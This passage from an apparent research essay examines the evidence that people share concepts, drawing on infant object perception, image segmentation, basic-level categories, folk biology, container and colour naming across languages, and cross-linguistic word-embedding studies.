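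The theorem therefore can't be the evidence that people share categories. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell say there is "ample empirical evidence" that different people's concepts converge. They give references for their parallel claims about AI systems. For people, they repeat the two everyday observations that language works at all and that babies learn words from a handful of examples, without citing a source. None of the paper's five references is an experiment on human concepts. Its case for human convergence therefore depends on whether successful communication requires shared meanings.

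### Coordinating without sharing concepts

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that successful communication doesn't show that people's concepts are similar. The usual view, which they call the socialization hypothesis, is that people in the same community develop similar concepts because they grow up in similar surroundings and learn from each other which concepts go with which words. They object that speakers never see each other's concepts. Speakers can detect only open disagreement, and its absence doesn't establish that they agree.

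A later paper, *Language without shared meaning* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2022), illustrates this with kittens. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on what kittens are, at what age a kitten becomes a cat, or what makes something cute. On this view, people in conversation negotiate how to use words. They have to agree that the animal in front of them is a "cat" and not a "dog", but they could do so with many different private concepts.

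Kabbach and Herbelot used simple language models, which represent each word by a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. They trained the models on different collections of text, to stand in for people with different experiences, and then kept whichever of each model's dimensions best reproduced human similarity ratings for a set of word pairs. This nearly always improved the match with the ratings, but it didn't reliably make the models more similar to one another overall. The improvement often came from dimensions specific to a model's own text. These models are very different from people, and Kabbach and Herbelot say that the work is not definite proof. But it does show that two systems can come to agree in their similarity judgments without their underlying representations becoming more alike.

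This could easily happen with cups. Suppose Alice and Bob each count 20 of the vessels in a house as cups. Both include the same 15 ordinary ones, but each also includes five odd vessels that the other leaves out. They agree on only 15 of the 25 vessels that either of them calls a cup, or 60%. But if 49 of every 50 conversations about cups are about the ordinary ones, Alice and Bob will misunderstand each other at most 2% of the time. In practice the rate will be lower, because if Alice asks for the cup when only one vessel is on the table, Bob will hand it over even if he wouldn't have called it a cup.

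Someone who believes in shared concepts could answer that each conversation rules out a few more of the private concepts a person might have, so after thousands of conversations there may be little room left for differences. Kabbach and Herbelot quote the psychologist Gregory Murphy's example of a child who thinks that "dog" means any four-legged mammal. Such a child would soon call a sheep a dog and confuse everyone. The reply is good for things that people often talk about, but it is weaker for the odd vessels, which come up too rarely for anyone to notice the disagreement.

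I think quick word learning is a better reply. If coordination explains agreement, people agree because they have adjusted to each other, but a child who correctly extends a word to new animals after one or two examples has not yet adjusted to anyone. The child and the adult must already have been disposed to generalise in similar ways. Kabbach and Herbelot could accept this and still hold that the child's concept of a cow differs from the adult's in many other ways. The word-learning experiments would not contradict them, because those experiments test only which things a child picks out.

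The argument still supports some agreement between people, mostly about extensions, the sets of objects that words apply to. People who share a language probably agree on the typical members of common categories, and they bring similar expectations to new words, or they could not learn them so fast. The argument gives much less support to the idea that people have the same inner concepts or draw the same category boundaries. Schoener and colleagues mention research showing that children's use of even an early word such as "bottle" does not fully match adults' until early adolescence, although a child may need only one example to start using the word.

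## Whether people divide a scene into the same objects

Word-learning experiments presuppose that a child who hears "cow" and looks at the right animal has already separated it from the grass and the fence. The light that reaches the eye doesn't mark those divisions. A black patch on the cow's side may look more like the shadow underneath than like the white patch next to it. If people divided scenes differently, they would be sorting different things, and it would be hard even to ask whether their categories were the same.

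### What infants treat as one object

Adults often divide up a scene by recognising the objects in it. For example, someone who knows what cellos look like can work out the shape of one that is mostly hidden behind its player. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (1990) points out in *Principles of Object Perception* that infants lack this knowledge for most kinds of object. Any divisions they make must come from something more basic.

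Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, proposes that three principles guide infants when they pick out objects and when they reason about where objects have gone:

- Cohesion: a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries. It doesn't fall apart, and it doesn't merge with the things it passes.
- Continuity: an object traces exactly one connected path through space and time. It can't jump from one place to another, or pass through another object.
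- Contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

Her 1990 list was a little different. It had four principles, including rigidity, the idea that objects tend to keep their shape as they move.

These principles give fairly clear answers about a mug of tea with a spoon in it. When someone lifts the mug, the handle comes too, so the two are one object. Someone can take the spoon out without moving the mug, so the spoon is a separate object. The tea moves with the mug but flows, splits into drops and takes the shape of its container, so it isn't an object in this sense.

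The list also has surprising omissions. Babies often see things fall, yet Spelke reports that young infants may not expect a falling object to land on a surface, and that six-month-olds showed no surprise when a hidden ball changed direction for no reason. She suggests that infants start with rules that have no exceptions, such as the rule that an object can't get from one place to another without crossing the space between. The rule that objects fall does have apparent exceptions, because many things stay up without visible support.

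### The rod and the block

The best-known test of how infants pick out objects is Kellman and Spelke (1983), *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*. Four-month-olds watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a tan block, which left only the rod's two ends visible. For half of the infants, the rod was actually two aligned pieces with a gap behind the block.

The experimenters showed the infant this scene repeatedly until its looking time fell by half. Then they took the block away and showed the infant, in turn, a complete rod and a broken rod with a gap where the block had been. Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, so an infant who had taken the two ends for one long rod should look longer at the broken rod, and one who had taken them for two short rods should look longer at the complete rod.

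Sixteen infants saw this display. Another 16 saw a version in which the top of the rod moved and the bottom stayed still, so Kellman and Spelke could check that babies don't simply prefer broken rods. A second experiment tested three more groups of 16 infants with a rod that didn't move at all. The figures below are the average rise in looking time, in seconds, from the last showing of the first scene to the first showing of each test rod.

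| What the infants saw first | Rise for the complete rod | Rise for the broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top end moving, bottom end still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still complete rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Still broken rod in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants who had seen the two ends move together were still bored by the complete rod but stared at the broken one, so they had apparently seen one rod. Infants who had seen the rod standing still showed no preference, although its ends were in line and had the same colour and texture. They could tell the two test rods apart, as the last two rows show, but they hadn't settled on whether the original rod was complete or broken.

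In a third experiment, Kellman and Spelke again started with a still rod behind the block, but this time the broken rod had a gap wider than the block, so parts the infants had seen earlier were missing. Now the infants looked longer at the pieces, which suggests that they had noticed the ends of the rod and hadn't taken it to stop at the edge of the block. Kellman and Spelke compare this to the way adults see a room. We don't think it stops at the edge of our vision, but we don't see it continue behind our heads in any particular way.

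Infants also seem to need more than colour and shape to separate two objects that touch. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, conclude that infants don't use similarity, smoothly continuing edges or simple overall form to find the boundary between adjacent objects, though adults use all three. Infants' reaching also suggests that they perceive objects. Von Hofsten and Spelke (1985), in *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, put a small object, a larger one and a background within reach of five-month-olds. The infants reached mainly for groups of surfaces that formed a unit, rather than for the nearest, smallest or moving surface.

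### How well the infant results hold up

Sixteen infants per group is a small sample, and most of the effect came from the first pair of test trials. There was no reliable difference on the second pair. But Spelke and colleagues list later studies that replicated the finding for four-month-olds, including one from Alan Slater's laboratory in Exeter.

Slater's group ran the experiment on newborns and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. They might not have been able to tell that the rod was behind the block, so Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1994), a team that included both Kellman and Spelke, moved the block 15 cm in front of the rod. The newborns still preferred the complete rod. In *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) made the task as easy as they could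 by cutting the block's height from 4.4 cm to 2.4 cm and putting the rod against a dotted background, so that it covered and uncovered dots as it moved. Thirteen of the 16 newborns, who were 42 hours old on average, looked more at the complete rod, which took up 66% of their looking time. Two-month-olds in another laboratory had seen one rod when the block was similarly short.

Later studies found this ability in newborns, which challenges what looked like good evidence that babies acquire it in their first two months. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, replaced smooth motion with stroboscopic motion, in which the object appears in one position after another. Newborns about three days old treated the partly hidden object as connected. Valenza and colleagues think newborns in earlier studies failed because their immature visual systems couldn't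 pick up the smooth motion. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, report another success and conclude that the ability works from birth "given the right conditions". Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, instead studied whether infants' eye movements and sensitivity to motion might explain why some come to see a whole rod.

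Researchers still disagree about how newborns divide a scene into objects, but much less about how four-month-olds do. The four-month-olds matter more for whether people divide scenes the same way, because a division that everyone makes by four months is shared, whether babies are born making it or learn it very quickly.

A broader complaint is that looking times are too noisy to support any of this. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The pool did not include the rod experiments, and most of its studies used impossible or unlikely events, such as a ball that hangs in mid-air. Infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected events, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. It was above zero in 62 of the 76 studies. One of two tests showed signs that journals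 had favoured positive results, and correcting for such a bias reduced the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method.

The effect is real but small enough that a study of 16 infants could easily miss it, so we should trust a single looking-time experiment less than a series of them. The rod experiment is somewhat more reliable because it assumes only that babies look longer at something new, which critics mostly accept. Its effect was also far larger than the average in the pooled studies.

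### People who gain sight late

People who gain sight later in life can describe what they see, unlike infants. Project Prakash treats blind children and adults in India and studies how their vision develops afterwards. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky et al., 2009) tested three people who had been blind from birth. Soon after treatment, they made little use of the cues that let most adults divide a still picture into objects, such as an edge that continues smoothly past an obstacle, or the corner formed where one outline runs behind another.

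When parts of an object moved together, however, the three could join them into a whole, and experience with moving objects helped them to recognise objects in still images later. After 10 to 18 months of sight, they could divide up many still scenes correctly with the cues that had not helped them at first.

This is the same order as in infants, with motion first and still cues later. Motion probably comes first because it is more reliable. Parts that move together nearly always belong to one object, while two patches of the same colour often don't. Someone who can find objects by their motion can then learn that objects tend to have smooth outlines and even colouring. If people learn the still cues this way, they should end up with much the same ones, because they all learn from how solid things behave.

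Three people can't establish that, and unlike babies, these three had handled cups and chairs for years and knew by touch that each was one thing. Recovery also varies. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* describes S.R.D., a woman who was blind until surgery at 12. Twenty years later her vision was still not sharp, but she did well on tests of complex visual tasks. M.M., the subject of *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade of Recovered Sight*, lost his sight at 3 and regained it in one eye at 46. More than a decade later, he still had trouble with objects and three-dimensional shapes. Evidently, experience can teach only some people to divide up a scene at a late age.

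### Outlining the objects in a photograph

A photograph has no motion, so people must divide it into objects using still cues and what they know about the things in it. If their use of these depended on personal habit, they would divide the same photograph differently.

Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, had people divide photographs of natural scenes into regions, with several people working on the same photograph. The Berkeley segmentation dataset, as it is known, became a standard test for computer programs that divide images into regions. Martin and colleagues found the human divisions "highly consistent", but the meaning of that phrase depends on how they scored consistency.

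Martin and colleagues wanted a score that counts two people's divisions of an image as consistent if they differ only in how finely they divide it. Suppose Ann outlines only the face in a portrait, while Ben outlines the face and each eye. Both drawings fit one hierarchy, in which a face contains two eyes. But Ann has one region where Ben has three, so a score based on matching identical regions would be very low.

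Their measure takes each pixel (each dot in the picture) in turn. Call the region that contains it in one drawing R₁, and the region that contains it in the other R₂. The error in one direction is:

error = (number of pixels in R₁ but not in R₂) / (number of pixels in R₁)

The error in the other direction swaps R₁ and R₂. The pixel's score is the smaller of the two errors. The score for the pair of drawings is the average over all pixels.

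Say the face covers 100 pixels and each eye covers 5. For a pixel in the left eye, Ann's region is the whole face and Ben's is the eye. Ann's region has 95 of its 100 pixels outside Ben's, so the error in that direction is 0.95. None of Ben's region lies outside Ann's, so the error in the other direction is 0. The smaller error counts, and it is also 0 for every other pixel in the face. Now suppose Carl draws a 100-pixel region that covers half of the face and an equal area of the wall behind it. For any pixel where his region overlaps Ann's, half of each region lies outside the other. Both errors are 0.5, and no hierarchy could contain both regions.

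A stricter version requires the same person to be the more detailed one across the whole picture. If Ann splits the background into wall and curtain while Ben leaves it whole, the first version still gives 0, but the stricter version does not.

The weakness of both measures is that they give a perfect score of 0 to two trivial drawings. A drawing that leaves the entire photograph as one region is consistent with any other, because every region anyone else draws is inside it. A drawing that makes each pixel its own region also scores 0. The measures therefore make sense only when both drawings have a reasonable number of regions.

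High consistency here means that people's boundaries rarely cross. People may still choose different levels of detail, which the measure is designed to ignore. Because of this problem of grain, two people can agree completely on how a scene could be divided and still give different answers when asked how many things are in it.

### Objects and substances in different languages

English grammar separates things from stuff. "Cup" is a count noun, so English speakers say "a cup" and "three cups". "Sand" is a mass noun, so they say "some sand" or "three buckets of sand". Quine suggested that children learn the distinction between things and stuff from this grammar. If he was right, people who grow up with a different grammar might not divide the world into objects the same way.

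Many languages have no such grammar. In Mandarin, "three pencils" is literally "three units of pencil". Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, works similarly, and the anthropologist John Lucy argued in 1992 that its nouns name what a thing is made of. He found that Yucatec speakers classified objects more by material than by shape, while English speakers did the reverse. Lucy and Gaskins (2003), in *Language Type and Referent Type*, criticise researchers for treating their own language's categories as the standard, as someone would by concluding that English speakers notice objects and Maya speakers overlook them.

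Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested Quine's suggestion that children learn to distinguish objects from substances by learning count and mass nouns. They tested English-speaking two-year-olds who didn't seem to have learned this grammar yet. The children still distinguished objects from substances when they extended a new word, so they can't have got the distinction from the grammar.

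That left open whether children who never meet such grammar would do the same. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, repeated the study with speakers of English and Japanese, which treats all nouns for lifeless things alike. The participants were two, two and a half, or four years old, or adults. Each heard a new word for one of three sorts of thing:

- a complex object, such as a wooden whisk
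- a simple object, such as a kidney-shaped piece of paraffin wax
- a substance, such as sand in the shape of an S

They then chose which of two other things the word also applied to. One had the same shape in a different material and the other had the same material in a different shape.

By the age of two, both English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children treated complex objects differently from substances. When they learned a word for a whisk, they applied it to other things of the same shape. The groups differed on simple objects and substances, where English speakers leaned more towards shape and Japanese speakers more towards material. A kidney-shaped lump of wax is ambiguous because it could be a kind of object defined by its shape or just a piece of wax that happens to have that shape.

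Language seems to affect how people resolve that ambiguity, but perhaps only when there is a word to interpret. In *Words as windows*, Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) develop an explanation that they credit partly to Li, Dunham and Carey. Count nouns, which apply to individual things, are more common in English than mass nouns, so an English speaker who hears an unfamiliar noun will guess that it is a count noun. A Japanese speaker has no reason to make this guess. On this account, the two groups see the wax in the same way but guess differently about the word. Experiments with Mandarin and English speakers support this explanation. The groups differed in five experiments in which people had to interpret a noun, but not in a sixth that involved no noun. In *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, Imai and Mazuka (2007) give language a larger role in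 how people think of a particular lump, but agree that the distinction between objects and substances is universal.

These experiments test whether people think of something as an object or as a substance. People agree on this for whisks but less so for lumps of wax. None of the experiments directly tests segmentation, since someone who thinks a new word means "wax" can still see where the lump ends. Grammar is also a poor guide to segmentation. English speakers wash "the dishes", which is countable, and French speakers wash *la vaisselle*, which is not, but presumably both can see where one plate stops and the next begins.

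### Heaps, clouds, waves and hands

Spelke supports her principles by appealing to adult intuition. Adults don't consider a shadow, or the dust floating in a room, to be one material body. Shadows violate these principles in several ways. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) note that two shadows blend when they meet, a shadow breaks apart when it moves from one surface to another, and it follows the object that casts it without having to touch it.

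A heap of sand fails the cohesion test too, because someone who tries to lift it gets only a handful, and two heaps pushed together become one. Clouds also split and merge. A wave isn't made of the same water from one moment to the next, and two waves can pass through each other. Yet adults count heaps, clouds and waves, so they must be using something besides the infant principles, probably a visible peak or edge and the fact that their language has a word for it. Two people looking at a choppy sea would easily agree that there are waves, but they probably wouldn't agree on how many.

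A hand is solid and has a familiar shape, but it is attached to an arm, so by the test of cohesion it is part of a single object, the whole person. By the test of rigidity, it might count as a separate object because it bends at the wrist. People can accept both answers. If one person outlines a man and another outlines his hand, the two outlines fit the same hierarchy, just as the face and the eyes did. People might still disagree about exactly where the hand ends, since no gap or edge marks the wrist.

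The evidence that people divide scenes the same way is strongest for whole objects that are solid, connected and move as a unit, such as mugs, stones and dogs. When people divide these objects into parts, their boundaries still mostly nest inside one another, but which parts they mark depends on what they are doing. A potter has reason to treat a mug's handle as a separate thing, while someone laying the table doesn't. Anyone who scores a learner against human outlines must therefore either specify a level of detail or accept any level that fits the hierarchy. For heaps and waves, human outlines may be too imprecise to score against.

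## Whether languages and cultures sort objects into the same kinds

Someone who has separated a dog from the grass around it still has to decide what kind of thing it is, and "poodle", "dog" and "animal" may all be correct. Two people could agree about which things each word applies to and still sort objects differently, if one usually thought in terms of animals and the other in terms of poodles. People who speak different languages might not even have the same categories to choose from.

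### Why "dog" beats "animal" and "poodle"

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that people favour one level in a hierarchy of categories, which they called the basic level. They started from the fact that some properties tend to occur together. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than one with fur. If every combination of properties were equally common, one way of dividing up the world would be as good as another.

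Narrow categories tell people more about their members, while broad categories let people ignore differences that don't matter. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level balances these advantages because it is the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

They made this more precise with cue validity, the probability that a thing with a certain attribute belongs to a category. A category's overall score is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes. Suppose a street has four poodles, four other dogs and eight cats. All 16 animals breathe and move by themselves. Four more attributes, such as barking, belong to every dog and no cat, and only the poodles have curly coats.

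| Category | Breathing and moving | Four dog attributes | Curly coat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 2 × 16/16 = 2 | | | 2 |
| dog | 2 × 8/16 = 1 | 4 × 8/8 = 4 | | 5 |
| poodle | 2 × 4/16 = 0.5 | 4 × 4/8 = 2 | 1 × 4/4 = 1 | 3.5 |

"Animal" scores low because animals have few attributes in common. "Poodle" scores lower than "dog" because most of a poodle's attributes also belong to other dogs. The total is not itself a probability. If it were, the broadest category would always score highest, since every dog is also an animal.

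The score depends on which attributes one counts, so Rosch and colleagues asked people to list them. They gave 200 psychology students names such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", drawn from nine hierarchies. Twenty students saw each name and had 75 seconds to list the object's attributes. An attribute counted if at least six of the twenty listed it. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. These are the corrected counts for six of the hierarchies, averaged over several items at the middle and bottom levels.

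| Example of the hierarchy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| fish, trout, rainbow trout | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture and tools, nearly all the common attributes appear at the middle level. Vehicles fit this pattern less closely, because the students also knew a good deal about sports cars and city buses in particular.

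Other measures gave the same level. When students described the movements they make when using each object, their descriptions shared only one movement for furniture but an average of 11.7 for chairs, tables and lamps. More specific names added almost no movements, because people sit on a kitchen chair much as they sit on any other chair. The basic level was also the broadest at which members of a category had similar outlines, and at which people could recognise a shape made by averaging several members. Children also learn basic-level names first.

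Rosch and colleagues left dogs out of the test items because English speakers often use "animal" to mean "mammal", which made the top of the hierarchy ambiguous. They also dropped food, because it cuts across too many other categories, and kept only items whose place in a hierarchy was obvious to all five judges in a separate group. The experiments therefore show that there is a basic level in hierarchies English speakers already agreed about, but not that every object has a basic level.

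### Where expertise and culture move it

Rosch and colleagues did not get the results they expected for the three hierarchies of living things. They had put "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" at the middle level because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that people's plant names centre on groups like oak and maple. But their students listed ten attributes for trees and only one more for oaks, so "tree" behaved like a basic-level category, as did "fish" and "bird". Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would have known enough about trout and salmon for those to be the basic-level categories instead.

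Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested dog experts and bird experts, and found that in their own field they used specific names as often as basic-level ones and sorted things into specific categories as fast as into basic-level ones.

A whole community can be expert in the living things around it. According to one view described in the encyclopedia of ISKO, a society for the study of how people organise knowledge, folk classification is accurate for things that matter in practical life, such as game animals, and much broader for things like ants. A city dweller's category "tree" may be broad because the differences between trees matter little in city life.

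But the level at which people name things isn't always the level they reason with. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, compared people raised in Michigan with Itza' Maya from Guatemala's Petén rainforest. In such experiments, people are told that some living things have an unfamiliar property, such as a disease, and judge whether a broader group has it too. Both groups favoured the level of oak and robin for these inferences. If the Americans had relied on the attributes they can list, they should have generalised freely from one tree to all trees, since trees seem much alike to them. An American who can't tell an oak from an elm apparently still expects oaks to share something that elms lack.

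So the basic level for trees depends on what people are asked to do. It is "tree" when an American lists attributes and "oak" when the same person guesses about hidden properties. A researcher scoring whether a learner had found the human basic level would have to choose between the two.

### Living things

Berlin also claimed, more broadly, that people everywhere arrange plants and animals in ranks. The highest rank is the kingdom, such as animal or plant. Life forms, such as tree, bird and fish, come next, followed by generic kinds, such as oak and robin. Some generic kinds divide further, as oak does into white oak and red oak. Groups at the same rank don't overlap, and each lies inside a single group of the rank above. People also use categories that cut across the ranks, such as edible plants or dangerous animals. This is compatible with Berlin's claim, which is only that every culture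 has one general-purpose arrangement in ranks.

Two cultures could have the same ranks but fill them differently, for instance by putting bats with birds. In a 1986 study, James Boster, Berlin and John O'Neill tested this by comparing scientific ornithology with the bird names of the Aguaruna and Huambisa, two Jivaroan-speaking peoples of the Peruvian Amazon. They showed people prepared specimens and asked what each bird was. When people gave two species the same names, or confused one with the other, the two were usually close relatives in the scientific classification.

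A year later, Boster reported that American students who knew nothing about South American birds sorted specimens in much the same way as both the Jivaroan speakers and the ornithologists. This is unusually good evidence about similarity, because the students couldn't have picked up the classification from either group and had only the birds' appearance to go on. It is weaker evidence about names, since the students had none for these birds.

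*The Tree of Life* (López, Atran, Coley, Medin and Smith, 1997) compared how Michigan students and Itza' Maya classify mammals. Both sorted the mammals of their own region into groups of things that go together, then combined or divided the groups until they formed a tree. The distance between two mammals was the number of levels up the tree to the first group containing both, and distances in the scientific classification were measured the same way. People within each culture largely agreed with one another, and the correlation between their distances and the scientific ones was close to 0.8 for both cultures.

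These figures do not directly compare Americans with the Itza', because the two groups sorted different animals. Even if the animals had been the same, two tables that each correlate at 0.8 with a third could correlate with each other anywhere from 0.28 to 1. However, López and colleagues found that the two groups tended to depart from scientific classification in similar ways. The Itza' made finer distinctions and paid more attention to where an animal lives and what it does there.

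The groups also used their trees differently. American students generally thought that a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals than one found in two similar mammals. The Itza' did not reason this way and were more likely to consider how a disease might spread through the forest. Two groups can therefore sort animals alike and still draw different inferences from those groupings. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran warn against treating the "standard populations" of industrialised societies, in practice often students, as typical of how people think about nature.

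### Household containers

A factory can make a container of any shape between a jar and a bottle, whereas no animals are halfway between dogs and cats. In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and three colleagues studied how people name objects whose shapes can vary this gradually. They photographed 60 ordinary containers, such as those for shampoo, peanut butter and juice, and asked speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name each one. The table shows how many containers were most often given each name.

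| Language | Names, with the number of containers |
|---|---|
| English | jar (19), bottle (16), container (15), can (5), jug (3), two other names (1 each) |
| Spanish | *frasco* (28), *envase* (6), *bidón* (6), twelve other names (20 in all) |
| Chinese | *píng* (40), *guàn* (10), *tǒng* (5), *hé* (4), *guǎn* (1) |

A Chinese speaker could use one word for two thirds of the 60 containers, while the Spanish speakers needed fifteen words for the whole set. Of the 1,770 possible pairs of containers, 841 have the same name in Chinese, but only 409 do in English. So at least 432 pairs have the same name in Chinese and different names in English, however the words are translated.

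Malt and colleagues also had people sort the photographs into piles by similarity. They counted how often people put each pair of containers in the same pile, then compared these counts across languages. For overall similarity, the counts correlated at around 0.9, far higher than the corresponding correlations for names. Chinese speakers did not see the 40 containers they call *píng* as much more alike than the other groups did.

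Speakers of different languages can agree on how similar objects are but still draw category boundaries in different places, because the boundaries can depend on a language's history. Suppose people have one word for glass bottles and another for clay pots, and somebody starts selling shampoo in squat plastic vessels. The first sellers might call these bottles because they hold liquid. The next product looks like the shampoo, so it is called a bottle too, and after a few more steps the word covers things that look very little like the original glass bottles. In another country, the first sellers might have started from the word for pots. Each new product is named after the earlier ones it resembles, so the final categories depend on the order in which the products arrived.

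Languages group cups and chairs differently. English speakers call a paper cup a cup, grouping it with teacups, but Russian speakers call it a *stakan*, the word they also use for a drinking glass. English speakers distinguish a chair from a sofa by how many people it seats, while Chinese speakers do so mainly by whether the seat is hard or upholstered.

### Colour

Colours are the best-studied case of categories with no gaps between them, although they are not objects. Researchers can print a chart on which the colours change in small steps, then record exactly where each speaker places the boundaries between colour terms. The World Color Survey did this in 110 languages, nearly all of them unwritten. Its fieldworkers showed around 25 speakers of each language 330 coloured chips, one at a time, and asked them to name each colour. The speakers then picked the best example of each colour term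 from the whole chart.

In 2005, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Richard Cook analysed the colours on a chart that speakers of different languages had chosen as the best examples of their colour terms. The choices clustered near the colours that English speakers choose as the best black, white, red, yellow, green and blue. If languages divided up colour arbitrarily, the choices would have spread out over the chart.

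Languages vary widely in how many basic colour terms they have. The Dani of New Guinea have two, roughly for light and warm colours and for dark and cool ones, while English has eleven. Many languages have a single term for green and blue. The boundaries between terms differ even where the number of terms is similar. The Berinmo, also of New Guinea, have five terms, and the boundary between two of them runs through the middle of what English speakers call green.

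People from different cultures would mostly agree on which colour chips are good examples of red, but they would disagree about where the category ends. For example, whether turquoise and grass count as the same colour depends on the language.

### Word meanings in 41 languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 41 languages using text rather than tests of speakers, which few researchers have time to run at that scale. It covered 1,010 meanings that dictionaries treat as translatable, such as "dog", "run" and "sister". For each language, it used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts.

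To compare a word with its translation, they found the word's 100 closest neighbours in one language, then looked up how close the translations of those neighbours are to the word's translation. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is the alignment in that direction. They repeated this starting from the other language and averaged the two results.

For example, the closest neighbours of English "beautiful" are "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of those words have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to *beau*, so French writers apparently use *beau* in rather different contexts. The correlation between the English and French similarities would be 0.16 for these three neighbours alone.

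Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. These words belong to tightly structured systems. For example, "five" has the same relation to "ten" in every language that counts in tens. But some Danish number words are still based on twenties, and these align slightly less well with other languages than the regular Danish ones.

Words for objects aligned less well. The score was 0.37 for "dog", 0.38 for "wind" and 0.28 for "water", but only 0.12 for "feather" and "branch". Thompson and colleagues expected concrete words to align better than abstract ones if vocabularies reflect natural divisions that everyone perceives, but they found no reliable relationship between concreteness and alignment.

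When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using embeddings from two different collections of text, the average alignment was 0.53, which is a rough ceiling for judging the scores between languages. If the measure were that reliable for every word, the usual correction for noise would raise "dog" from 0.37 to about 0.70, and "feather" from 0.12 to about 0.23. That would mean speakers of different languages use their words for dogs in fairly similar ways, but still differ greatly in how they use their words for feathers.

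The alignment scores correlated weakly with human ratings of how well words translate each other, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English words and 0.29 for Japanese and English. Alignment also tended to be lower for words with larger differences between languages in how consistently people name pictures. In one dataset, all the Spanish speakers called a clothes hanger a *percha*, while 77% of English speakers said "hanger" and only 33% of Italians agreed on the most common Italian name.

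Noise alone also can't explain why some pairs of languages aligned better than others. Alignment was higher between languages that are more closely related historically, whose speakers live closer together and whose cultures share more traits, such as how people get their food. The link with culture held after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and history, and it was strongest for words about food, time, animals and the body.

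Even so, a low score doesn't mean that two words refer to different objects. A Finnish speaker and a Spanish speaker could point to exactly the same branches but write about them in different contexts, because one writes about forestry and the other about pruning olives. Thompson and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate of the differences between languages, arguing that adding information missing from the text could only lower alignment. This is doubtful, because much of what text leaves out, such as how a dog moves or how heavy a stone feels, is probably the same for everyone, and including it might well raise alignment.

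Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found instead that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Languages also differed less in how words relate within a topic than in how topics relate to each other. Both teams found that meanings differ more between more distant cultures, but whether words for objects are especially stable seems to depend on the method.

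### Newer comparisons of words, pictures and sketches

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, applied representational similarity analysis to 196 basic words in 81 languages, using representations from two multilingual language models. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.09 with the first model and 0.07 with the second. It was higher for a "socio-cultural" group of words than for words about nature and motion (0.13 versus 0.08 with the first model, and 0.08 versus 0.02 with the second).

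These correlations are tiny, though in every group the real match was better than any produced by shuffling the words 2,000 times. Wang and colleagues fed the models single words without context, which makes their meanings hard to extract, so the low correlations may reflect the models more than the speakers. They had to drop Javanese because over half of its words produced duplicate representations. The contrast between groups is also less surprising than it sounds, because the socio-cultural group includes numbers, colours and time words. Wang and colleagues tested no human participants, and offer the contrast as a prediction about human judgements.

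Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories. The sketches came from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a named thing while a program tries to guess it.

For each concept, a clustering program grouped sketches that looked alike. Nearly everyone draws a doughnut the same way, but people draw pizzas as slices or whole pies, and phones as landlines or several kinds of smartphone. The typical concept had two clusters. Pera and colleagues then compared countries by how often their players drew each version. The resulting pattern matched the countries' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs, 32% more closely than a similar pattern made from word embeddings did.

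This is strong evidence that people in different places draw things differently, but weaker evidence that they have different categories. A sketch records the version of an object that comes to mind under time pressure, or the one that is easiest to draw. Someone who draws a slice of pizza would surely still recognise a whole one, and the two clusters of fish sketches are fish that face left and fish that face right. Also, players in the United States drew 41% of the sketches.

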